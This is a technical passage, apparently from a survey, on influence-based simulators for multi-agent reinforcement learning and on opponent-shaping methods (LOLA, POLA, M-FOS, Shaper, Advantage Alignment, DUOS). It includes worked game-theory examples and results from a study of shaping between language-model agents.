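Here $V^*$ is the best possible return, $V^{\hat{\pi}}$ is the return from the policy planned with the approximate influence $\hat{I}$, $H$ is the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities, for the history where this sum is largest.

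The bound is very conservative. With rewards of at most $R_{\max}$ per step, an agent can never lose more than $2HR_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative once the error reaches $1/H$. For the bound to be useful over 100 steps, a yes-or-no forecast would have to be within half a percentage point of the true probability after every possible history. The actual loss may be zero even when the bound is large. If the rover's true chance of receiving a plan at the next step is 50% and its estimate is 45%, the bound allows a loss of 50 over five steps, but the rover still makes the right decision because both numbers are above one third.

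A second version of the bound replaces the error with $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(I \,\|\, \hat{I})}$. Such networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that the network cannot change, so this training also minimises the KL divergence. However, training reduces the average error, while the bound depends on the worst-case error.

In tests on the rover problem, a small traffic network and a firefighting task, prediction errors fell and the agent's return rose as the prediction network trained. In the rover problem, the return was close to optimal after six passes through the data. Congeduti and colleagues also report that error and lost reward were correlated. They measured this correlation during training, when both would be expected to improve, so it is weaker evidence that the error can identify the better of two fully trained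 networks.

*Influence Learning in Complex Systems* (Congeduti, Rocchetta and Oliehoek, 2025) investigated how hard the influence is to learn in three larger systems: a power grid in which 100 participants trade energy, a network of traffic lights, and a computer network whose administrators decide which faulty machines to restart. The models were trained on 500 simulated runs of each system. The table gives the cross-entropy of their predictions on new runs, for logistic regression, a simple model without memory cells, and for three sizes of LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Lower is better, but the cross-entropy generally can't reach zero because the sources are partly random.

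| System | Logistic regression | LSTM, under 200 parameters | LSTM, 1,000 parameters | LSTM, 10,000–15,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 3.85 | 3.81 | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Traffic | 5.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Computer network | 1.97 | 1.69 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The power grid is complicated, but its influence on one participant was easy to predict. Traffic required a predictor with more capacity because there were many sources to predict, and the computer network required one because its runs were longer. Even there, an LSTM with 1,000 parameters did much better than a logistic regression with over a million.

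The networks could also predict much longer runs than those they trained on. After training on 30-step traffic runs, an LSTM had an average cross-entropy of 3.68 over 500 steps, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. But training runs have to be long enough for the system to settle into its usual behaviour. In a simple game with four agents, all but the first copied their neighbour's previous action, so the first agent's choice took three steps to reach the last agent. Training on two steps gave excellent predictions for those two steps and poor ones later. Training on six steps was enough for nearly perfect predictions over 200 steps.

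These results concern prediction, not the rewards of agents that use the predictions. The training data came from an agent that acted at random, so a trained agent may reach histories that were rare in the data, where the predictions are likely to be worse.

### Training many agents at once

In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) trained up to 100 agents at the same time. Each agent has its own small simulator and a network that learns to predict the influence of the rest of the system. The simulators run in parallel, so adding agents adds relatively little to the training time.

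In the traffic task, each agent controls the lights at one junction, and its influence network predicts whether a car will enter from each of four lanes. In the warehouse task, robots collect items from shelves they share with their neighbours. A robot's network predicts where the four neighbours are, and its simulator removes any item that a neighbour would have reached first.

Training 100 traffic agents for 4 million steps took less than 6 hours. Suau and colleagues estimate that the same training would have taken more than 10 days, about 40 times as long, in a single simulator of the whole city. They had to estimate this because runs on their computers were limited to a week.

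The separately trained agents also performed better. In the four-agent runs, where both methods completed all 4 million steps, agents in separate simulators steadily reached good policies, while those in the shared simulator often got stuck with poor ones. The gap was larger in the warehouse. Agents did badly when their influence networks were untrained, so the separate simulators were not enough by themselves.

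All the agents are learning, which breaks the assumption that the others' policies are fixed. Suau and colleagues therefore periodically collect new data from the full simulator and retrain the influence networks. With 25 agents, the influence networks for the traffic task needed retraining at least once every million steps. In the warehouse task, training them once at the start was enough, and retraining every 100,000 steps made the agents perform worse.

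An outdated influence network can be useful because it gives the agent a stable environment to learn in. In a shared simulator, each agent has to keep adapting to the others' temporary mistakes and experiments. With a fixed influence network, the environment is somewhat wrong but stays the same until the network is retrained.

The error may also be too small to matter. Suau and colleagues prove that two influence distributions lead to the same best policy if the value of the best action is far enough above that of the second best. For the rover, a drop in the chance of a plan from 50% to 40% would not change the best action. If the chance fell to 30%, waiting a step would be worth 5.9 and crossing at once would be worth 6, so a rover that kept the old estimate would wait and lose 0.1.

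These simulators suit systems with clear regions and few connections between them, such as road, water and telecommunications networks. The designer has to identify the influence sources and build a good simulator of each region. Running many simulators at once takes more memory in total, although they can be split across several smaller computers.

### One estimate for all the other agents

When many agents affect the same thing, an agent may need to model only their combined effect. For example, if its reward depends on how many others choose a certain road, its local model can include that number and leave out which agents chose the road.

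*Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to three robot arms that lift a disc together without communicating. Each arm controls three joints, so predicting the actions of the other two arms would require six numbers. The method uses two instead, intended to represent how the other arms together shift the disc horizontally. With ten arms, predicting the actions of the other nine would require 27 numbers, but the collective estimate would still require two.

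A small network calculates the two numbers $c^{-i}$ from the state of the disc, $s^o$, which consists of its height and tilt:

$$c^{-i} = e_\psi(s^o)$$

The arm's policy then receives these numbers along with the disc's state and the arm's own joint angles. Luo and colleagues trained ten sets of arms for 40,000 episodes each. Nine learned to lift the disc to the target height of about 1.36 metres, and the tenth reached about 1.3 metres. A single controller for all three arms succeeded in all ten runs. Separately controlled arms without the estimate learned much less well, even though their policies also received the disc's state.

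This shows that the extra network helps, but not that it measures influence. Its output depends only on the disc's state, which the policy already receives, so it adds no information about the other arms. It is trained to output numbers that increase the arm's own estimate of future reward, whereas the influence networks above learn to match what the other arms did. Luo and colleagues justify this by treating the network as an approximation of the other arms' policies, which are learning to maximise the same reward. The argument would fail if the other agents had different goals, because the network's output would then tend to represent them as helping. A more direct test would compare its two numbers with the movements of the disc that the other arms caused.

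## Influence on how another agent learns

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its policy to influence how the others learn, whereas an influence point describes the effect of given policies. Most later work builds on Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method by Foerster and colleagues. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next policy update and works out how its own policy affects that update.

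### Deriving LOLA

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and let $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ and $V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ be their expected returns. A naive learner in agent 1's place moves $\theta_1$ a small step along the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$, the direction that raises its return fastest if $\theta_2$ stays put. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the return it will get after agent 2 has taken one naive learning step:

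$$V_1(\theta_1,\, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here $\eta$ is agent 2's learning rate. Agent 1's parameters now matter in two places, because they affect its return directly and also affect the step $\Delta\theta_2$. For a small step, the return is approximately $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$. Differentiating this with respect to $\theta_1$ gives three terms:

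$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)\,\Delta\theta_2 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$$

- The ordinary gradient, $\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1$, is what a naive learner follows.
- The look-ahead correction, in the middle, adjusts agent 1's policy to where agent 2 is heading. It takes agent 2's step as given.
- The shaping term, on the right, multiplies agent 1's effect on agent 2's step by what agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy moves.

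The look-ahead correction is a form of opponent modelling, since it predicts a change and responds to it. Only the shaping term measures influence. Foerster and colleagues dropped the look-ahead correction from their learning rule to focus on shaping, but some later methods keep it.

### A stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose that each gets 4 if both hunt the stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3. If agent 1 hunts stag with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, their expected rewards are

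$$V_1 = 4pq + 3(1-p), \qquad V_2 = 4pq + 3(1-q)$$

Let both probabilities be 0.7 and agent 2's learning rate be 0.1. The ordinary gradient for agent 1 is $4q - 3 = -0.2$, so a naive learner moves towards hare. Agent 2 faces the same incentive, and its next step is $0.1 \times (4p - 3) = -0.02$. Agent 1's gradient changes by 4 per unit of $q$, so the look-ahead correction is $4 \times (-0.02) = -0.08$. For the shaping term, agent 1 gains $4p = 2.8$ per unit of $q$, and agent 2's step changes by $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ per unit of $p$.

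| Term | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.20 | Hare |
| Look-ahead correction | −0.08 | Hare |
| Shaping term | $2.8 \times 0.4 = +1.12$ | Stag |
| Total | +0.84 | Stag |

Predicting agent 2's next step makes hunting hare slightly more attractive to agent 1, because agent 2 is about to hunt stag less often. Agent 1 starts to hunt stag more often only when it takes into account that doing so makes stag more attractive to agent 2.

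Two naive learners with the same starting probability of hunting stag end up hunting it only if that probability is above 0.75. If both use all three terms, starting above about 0.58 is enough. The result also depends on how fast agent 2 learns. If its learning rate were below about 0.019, the total would still point towards hare, because agent 2 would respond too little to make up for the immediate loss.

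### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ now standing for the probabilities of cooperating, the expected rewards in a single round are

$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q, \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 2p$$

Agent 2's gradient is −1 whatever $p$ is. Agent 1 strongly affects agent 2's reward, raising it by 2 when it cooperates, but doesn't affect agent 2's incentive to defect, so the shaping term is zero. The look-ahead correction is also zero. This leaves the ordinary gradient of −1, so a LOLA agent defects like any other agent.

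The exact zero depends on these payoffs. If mutual cooperation paid 3, mutual defection paid 1, and an agent who defected alone got 5 while the other got 0, agent 2's gradient would be $-1 - p$. Agent 1's cooperation would make defection more tempting to agent 2, so the shaping term would push agent 1 even harder towards defecting.

In the repeated game, agent 1 can make its cooperation depend on what agent 2 did. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability $b$ after agent 2 defects and $b + r$ after agent 2 cooperates, while agent 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. If we ignore the first round and discounting, agent 2's average reward is $-2 - q + 2(b + rq)$, and its gradient with respect to $q$ is $2r - 1$. Agent 2 therefore learns to cooperate when $r$ is above one half. Agent 1 can now influence agent 2's incentive, so the shaping term is no longer zero.

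When $r = 0$, $q = 0.3$ and the learning rate is 0.1, agent 1's ordinary gradient with respect to $r$ is −0.3, because rewarding agent 2's cooperation means giving up the gains from defecting. The look-ahead correction adds 0.1 and the shaping term adds 0.4, which brings the total to +0.2. Agent 1 therefore raises $r$, becoming more responsive and moving towards tit-for-tat.

### What LOLA achieved

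Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using policies that depend only on the previous round. Over 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation, and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. Naive learners averaged −1.98. They were also counted as playing tit-for-tat 21% of the time, but that count must be loose, since hardly any of them can have been cooperating with an average that low. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17 and its tit-for-tat share to 66%.

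The next table shows what happens when different learners meet. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent is itself a LOLA agent.

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two the other agent uses. A naive learner also gains when the other agent uses LOLA, though less than the LOLA agent does. Going one level deeper, by modelling a LOLA agent as a LOLA learner, made both agents worse off.

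In repeated matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the only equilibrium is for both players to play heads half the time. LOLA agents settled on this equilibrium in 99% of cases, while naive learners never did.

Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, a two-agent version of the game described earlier, in which taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. Naive learners took every coin they could. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its actions instead of reading its parameters.

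LOLA makes the strong assumption that the agent knows the other's rewards and learning rule. It looks only one update ahead, although the effects of shaping may take many updates to build up. The shaping term contains second derivatives, which are noisy when estimated from sampled games. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

### Repairing the learning rule

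Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that mutual shaping can leave both agents worse off. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses, which they want to make small, are

$$L_1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L_2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y$$

Each rider would like to pedal forwards, but both lose if their forces don't roughly cancel. Naive learners settle where $x + y = 1$, with an average loss of zero. A LOLA rider pedals harder because it expects the other to give way. When both riders use LOLA with a learning rate of 0.1, they end up at $x + y = 4/3$, with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

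Removing the shaping term from LOLA leaves LookAhead, a method Chongjie Zhang and Victor Lesser proposed in 2010. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, LookAhead converges to a stable resting point of the game if it starts near one. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), keeps the shaping term and multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight falls when shaping would pull the agents against LookAhead's direction, and it shrinks towards zero near a resting point. SOS has the same convergence guarantee as LookAhead, reached zero average loss in the tandem game, and did about as well as LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

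The guarantee has a drawback in the stag hunt. At 0.7, LookAhead's gradient is −0.28 and the shaping term is +1.12, so the two conflict. With Letcher and colleagues' settings for the prisoner's dilemma, SOS would give the shaping term a weight of 0.125, making the total −0.14, and both agents would move toward hare.

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) addresses the false assumption that the other agent is naive. An obvious fix is to add levels, so that second-order LOLA models LOLA, third-order LOLA models second-order LOLA, and so on. If the updates converge as levels are added, the two agents end up with correct views of each other, but they may not converge. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, for example, the predicted steps roughly double with each level.

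Consistent LOLA, or COLA, skips the levels. It trains two neural networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to output updates that satisfy both of these equations at once:

$$f_1 = -\alpha \nabla_1 L_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha \nabla_2 L_2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2)$$

Each agent's update is then correct given the other's actual update. COLA converged at higher learning rates than LOLA. It was also the only method tested that reliably reached the fair outcome in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes to split 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2 and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA found a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat at a high learning rate, but at a low one the agents defected under every method.

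Researchers had suspected that LOLA's arrogance came from its false assumption about the other agent. Willi and colleagues proved that this is not the whole explanation, because even consistent agents, which know exactly how the other will respond, can try too hard to influence each other and leave the tandem game's good resting points.

### The same policy with different parameters

LOLA's update depends on how the agents store their policies. Suppose the stag hunters store the log-odds of hunting stag instead of the probability. With the same learning rate of 0.1, agent 2's next step changes its probability about 23 times less. The look-ahead correction and the shaping term shrink by the same factor relative to the ordinary gradient. In the units used before, the total is now −0.15 instead of +0.84, so agent 1 becomes more likely to hunt hare.

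Each answer is correct for one version of agent 2, because the two versions learn at different speeds. But an agent that has only watched agent 2 play cannot tell which version it is facing. An opponent model can therefore reproduce the other agent's behaviour perfectly and still give LOLA the wrong update.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, identified this problem and proposed a method called POLA. A POLA agent limits how far its behaviour changes in one update, rather than how far its parameters move:

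$$\theta_1' = \arg\max_{\theta}\; V_1\big(\pi_\theta,\, \pi_{\theta_2'(\theta)}\big) - \beta\, D\big(\pi_{\theta_1} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

$D$ is a divergence between policies, such as the KL divergence, and $\theta_2'(\theta)$ is the result of agent 2 solving the same kind of problem in response to $\theta$. Since the formula depends only on behaviour, two parameterisations of the same policy lead to the same new behaviour. The agent still does not know how fast the other learns, so it assumes instead that the other also limits its changes in behaviour.

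An exact solution usually takes too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with many small gradient steps. In 20 runs of an iterated prisoner's dilemma where agents remembered only the previous round, tuned LOLA always found tit-for-tat when the policies were simple tables. With neural networks, it failed when the payoffs made cooperation less rewarding, and it failed completely when the researchers re-encoded the tables. POLA succeeded with both tables and networks, and it usually succeeded with the re-encoded tables. When agents remembered the whole history of play, POLA cooperated much more reliably than LOLA. It did nearly as well with a model learned from the opponent's actions as with direct access to the opponent's parameters.

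In Zhao and colleagues' version of the Coin Game, LOLA agents quickly learned to take every coin. This suggests that LOLA's success is sensitive to the set-up, but it doesn't overturn the earlier 80% figure, because Zhao and colleagues say that their LOLA results are not directly comparable with the original ones. POLA needs many simulated games for each update, and the experiments gave it a perfect simulator.

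### Shaping as a game of its own

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, or M-FOS, drops the derivatives altogether. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, describe a second game played above the first. One step of this meta-game is a whole episode of the original game. Its state consists of both agents' current policies, the shaper's action is to choose its own next policy, and its reward is the return from the next episode. The shaper learns to maximise the total over many episodes:

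$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_1\big(\theta_1^{\,t},\, \theta_2^{\,t}\big)$$

The other agent's learning rule is part of the meta-game's transition function. If that rule is fixed, the meta-game is stationary, and the shaper can use ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. It learns the effects of its behaviour by trial and error, across 100 updates in the matrix games instead of one. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises LOLA differently, by differentiating through whatever the other agent updates, whether parameters or beliefs.

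Against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS discovered extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In a simple example using the responsive policy from before, agent 1 always defects after agent 2 defects and cooperates 60% of the time after agent 2 cooperates. If agent 2 always defects, both get −2. If agent 2 always cooperates, it gets −1.8 and agent 1 gets −0.6. Agent 2 therefore does best by cooperating, but agent 1 takes most of the gain. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS could also exploit LOLA agents.

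M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose how to play. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two with a single recurrent network called Shaper. Its memory lasts through a series of episodes, so it holds both what happened earlier in the current episode, which tit-for-tat needs, and how the other agent has changed between episodes. The paper compares Shaper with M-FOS and the Good Shepherd, a fixed policy that remembers at most one round and is chosen for its effect on learners. The table shows average rewards against a naive learner in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

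| Agent | Its own reward | Naive learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |

Any agent can secure −2 by always defecting, so a learner that scores −2.8 has not found its best response. Shaper appears to profit from the learner's slowness as well as its incentives, by changing its own play before the learner has caught up. Memory across episodes helps Shaper do this. When the other agent stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper switched to exploiting that agent's frozen policy and earned −0.8, compared with −1.25 for a version without that memory.

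Shaping raised both agents' rewards in a larger game called *IPD in the Matrix*. Agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when two agents interact, the coins each holds determine how likely it is to cooperate. Two naive learners earned 5.6 each per episode, but when Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.4 and the learner 21.5. Early in training, Shaper collected most of the coins, especially the defect coins. This left the learner with mainly cooperate coins, which earned it some reward, so it learned to prefer them. Shaper changed how the other agent learned by changing the situations it learned from, which is a form of state influence.

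Khan and colleagues also found faults in the Coin Game. The Good Shepherd has almost no memory, but it did about as well as Shaper in this game because the positions of agents and coins often show who has just taken what. An experienced agent could also reach all the coins first, leaving a beginner with nothing to learn from. High scores in the game may therefore reflect skill at collecting coins as much as skill at shaping.

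### Advantage Alignment

A different line of work avoids simulating the other agent's updates. LOQA, by Milad Aghajohari and others, assumes that the other agent chooses actions with higher expected returns more often. Those expected returns depend on the shaper's policy, so the shaper can change the other agent's behaviour by changing what each action is worth to it. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a small change in the advantage that the agent learns from:

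$$A_1^{*}(t) = A_1(t) + \beta\gamma \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_1(k) \Big) A_2(t)$$

$A_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s advantage from the joint action at time $t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent 1, in which case the formula favours actions that benefit agent 2. It favours actions that harm agent 2 if things have gone worse than expected for agent 1.

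Applied to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this produces tit-for-tat. Suppose that both agents toss a fair coin in every round. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1's advantage averages +1, and when agent 2 defects it averages −1. Agent 1's own choice has the same effect on agent 2. Cooperating has an ordinary advantage of −0.5 for agent 1, and defecting +0.5. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.96$, the modified advantages are:

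| Agent 2's last move | Agent 1 cooperates | Agent 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | $-0.5 + 0.92 = +0.42$ | $+0.5 - 0.92 = -0.42$ |
| Defected | $-0.5 - 0.92 = -1.42$ | $+0.5 + 0.92 = +1.42$ |

Agent 1 learns to copy agent 2's last move. Duque and colleagues trained agents that did learn policies close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, these agents cooperated with copies of themselves and were not exploited by an agent that took every coin.

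The Advantage Alignment paper proves that, under a technical condition on how the policies are parameterised, LOLA's shaping term is a sum of products of the two agents' advantages. LOLA and Advantage Alignment differ more in how they compute the effect on the other agent's learning than in their aims. Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives, so it can be added to PPO, but the agent still has to estimate how good each outcome is for the other agent.

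### More than two players

Most of these experiments involve two agents. The LOLA derivation extends to more, and Letcher and colleagues' convergence proofs cover any number. Willi and colleagues leave larger groups to future work, and Zhao and colleagues do the same with tests of a many-agent version of POLA. But Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, a many-player game like Harvest, and report state-of-the-art results.

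*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for agent $i$ in a larger group:

$$A_i^{*}(t) = A_i(t) + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_i(k) \Big) A_j(t)$$

The bracketed term is the same for every other agent $j$. If one neighbour has helped agent $i$ a great deal and another has harmed it slightly, agent $i$ learns to favour actions that benefit both. An action that helps one as much as it harms the other gets no extra credit or penalty. Agent $i$ can therefore reward or punish the others only as a group. To single out the agent responsible, it would need to know how much each of the others had affected its return, which measures of incoming influence estimate.

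### Language-model agents

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (October 2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested shaping between language models. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and each chose a move by producing a single token. In each trial they played five episodes of 20 rounds. One agent, the naive learner, updated its parameters with PPO after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward. The shaper's prompt contained the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred. The shaper had no access to the naive learner's parameters.

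The table shows average rewards per round after training, over five random seeds with a shaper. Without a shaper, both agents were naive learners.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

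In both games, the shaper led the naive learner into a bad policy when a better one was available. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents cooperated often at the start of training. The shaper then cut its own cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and slowly reduced it until the shaper almost always defected. The learner went on cooperating, though it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, the learner could have averaged zero by playing at random.

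An agent that received a similar summary but trained like a naive learner could not shape effectively, so the extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain the result. The shaper also won against learners that began with cooperation probabilities of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. In the stag hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners ended with both agents hunting hare, while every run with a shaper ended with both hunting stag.

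The study used one small model and games with two actions. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that agents able to talk might signal or negotiate, which could strengthen or weaken shaping. The results also don't show what would happen to a deployed model that doesn't train on its interactions, because this kind of shaping works through the other agent's updates.

### Learned update rules

LOLA's update rule was derived by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) introduced DUOS, a method that trains a neural network to be the update rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network takes as input the agent's observations, actions and rewards, together with the agent's own payoffs. It then outputs how much to change the agent's log-odds of each action in each situation. The network isn't given the other agent's parameters,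 rewards or learning rule.

Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise an agent's return over lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. At first, they put 40% of the training weight on games against a copy, 40% on games against naive learners, and the rest on games against agents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later they added opponents trained to exploit the rule, which cut its exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

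In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated about half the time at first. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. This is unusually direct evidence of shaping, because the learner's cooperation depended on the sequence of policies it met, not just on the final one.

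In a tournament over five games, DUOS had the highest average score, 0.815 on a scale where 1 means being the best entrant in every game. Shaper scored 0.713, M-FOS 0.614 and a naive learner 0.391. Lee and colleagues left LOQA and Advantage Alignment out of the ranking because they could not reproduce the published results. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, it gained from reaching good outcomes rather than from beating the other player. In the Coin Game, the learned rule was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning, with no shaping.

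### Cooperation or exploitation

A shaper maximises its own return, so whether the other agent benefits depends on the game and on how that agent responds. In the stag hunt, the same outcome is best for both agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best when it defects and the other cooperates. A naive learner has no defence against this because it does not model why its incentives are changing.

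A shaper's behaviour also depends on the partners it trains with. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit when it trains against naive learners, and to reciprocate when two M-FOS agents train against each other. Training two shapers together from scratch was unstable, so Lu and colleagues began with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. DUOS trained with both kinds of partner. It learned to exploit naive learners but cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4% of rounds, and it behaved similarly with versions from separate training runs. It had to tell the two kinds of partner apart from their behaviour alone. Some sequence-model agents also infer what kind of learner they face from the history of play.

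Changing the shaper's reward can also produce cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation until that was its best outcome, and left the other agent's payoffs unchanged. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, with the naive learner earning 2.86 instead of 1. This shows that a shaper that prefers mutual cooperation can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but the shaper no longer faced a dilemma. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, it cooperated and the other agent defected.

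Agents that have only ever shaped naive learners can do badly when they meet each other. In *IPD in the Matrix*, Shaper earned 22.4 with a naive learner but 7.3 with M-FOS, which earned 5.1, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. The problem is worse in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, Shaper and M-FOS drove straight because a naive learner learns to swerve. DUOS did not swerve for them, so they mostly crashed.

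## What each approach captures in the same small games

Researchers usually test influence measures and opponent models in different games, which makes the two hard to compare. The games below are small enough to analyse by hand with both methods. In each one, agent A models agent B, whose policy doesn't change.

### Matching pennies against a biased player

A and B each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins 1 from B if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. They play only one round, but A has seen B show heads 60% of the time against other people.

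B chooses without seeing A's move, so A's action influence is zero. A still gains from modelling B. If A shows heads, it wins with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 0.2 a round, compared with 0 if it tossed a fair coin. The estimate doesn't have to be precise. After watching 25 rounds, A has about an 85% chance of having seen more heads than tails, so its expected reward from showing the side B has shown more often is about 0.14 a round.

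A does have return influence on B. Whatever B shows, A's choice determines whether B wins or loses 1, so the impact sample that Pieroth and colleagues use is 2. It would also be 2 if B tossed a fair coin, even though A's choice would then make no difference to B's expected return. This is because the impact sample takes B's actual move as given, and A doesn't know that move when it chooses.

### A single prisoner's dilemma against a sure defector

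Suppose A and B play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and B always defects. A can predict B perfectly, and its best response is to defect, which gives it −2 instead of the −3 it would get by cooperating. A's action influence is again zero, but its choice changes B's reward by 2, from −2 if A defects to 0 if A cooperates.

A purely selfish agent can ignore those 2 points. But if A values each of B's points at $w$ of its own, cooperating loses it 1 point and brings a benefit it values at $2w$, so A should cooperate when $w$ is above one half. A cannot decide this from the prediction that B will defect, because that prediction would be the same in a game where A's cooperation did nothing for B. Jaques and colleagues propose a kind of "empathy" for future work, in which an agent estimates how its own behaviour affects another agent's expected return. To do this,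 A would have to model B's rewards as well as its moves.

### Tit-for-tat and its opposite

In the repeated game, suppose that A cooperates at random half the time, and B either plays tit-for-tat or always plays the opposite of A's last move. Knowing A's move then removes all uncertainty about B's next move, so A has 1 bit of influence on either opponent.

The best responses are opposite. A's reward in each round is −2, minus 1 if A cooperates, plus 2 if B cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers A's reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, so A should cooperate when the discount factor is above one half, as before. Against the contrarian, cooperating lowers A's reward by 1 now and by 2 in the next round, so A should always defect. At $\gamma = 0.96$, cooperating once changes A's discounted return by +0.92 against tit-for-tat and by −2.92 against the contrarian.

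A strategy model that counts B's moves separately after A cooperates and after A defects distinguishes the two opponents. B's cooperation rate after A cooperates minus its rate after A defects is +1 for tit-for-tat and −1 for the contrarian. KL divergence and mutual information do not preserve this sign.

An agent with the social influence reward would still learn to treat the two opponents differently, because it also receives ordinary reward. With an influence weight of 1 per bit, it does best by cooperating about 65% of the time with tit-for-tat and 12% with the contrarian. It never settles on one action, because an action it always takes earns no influence reward.

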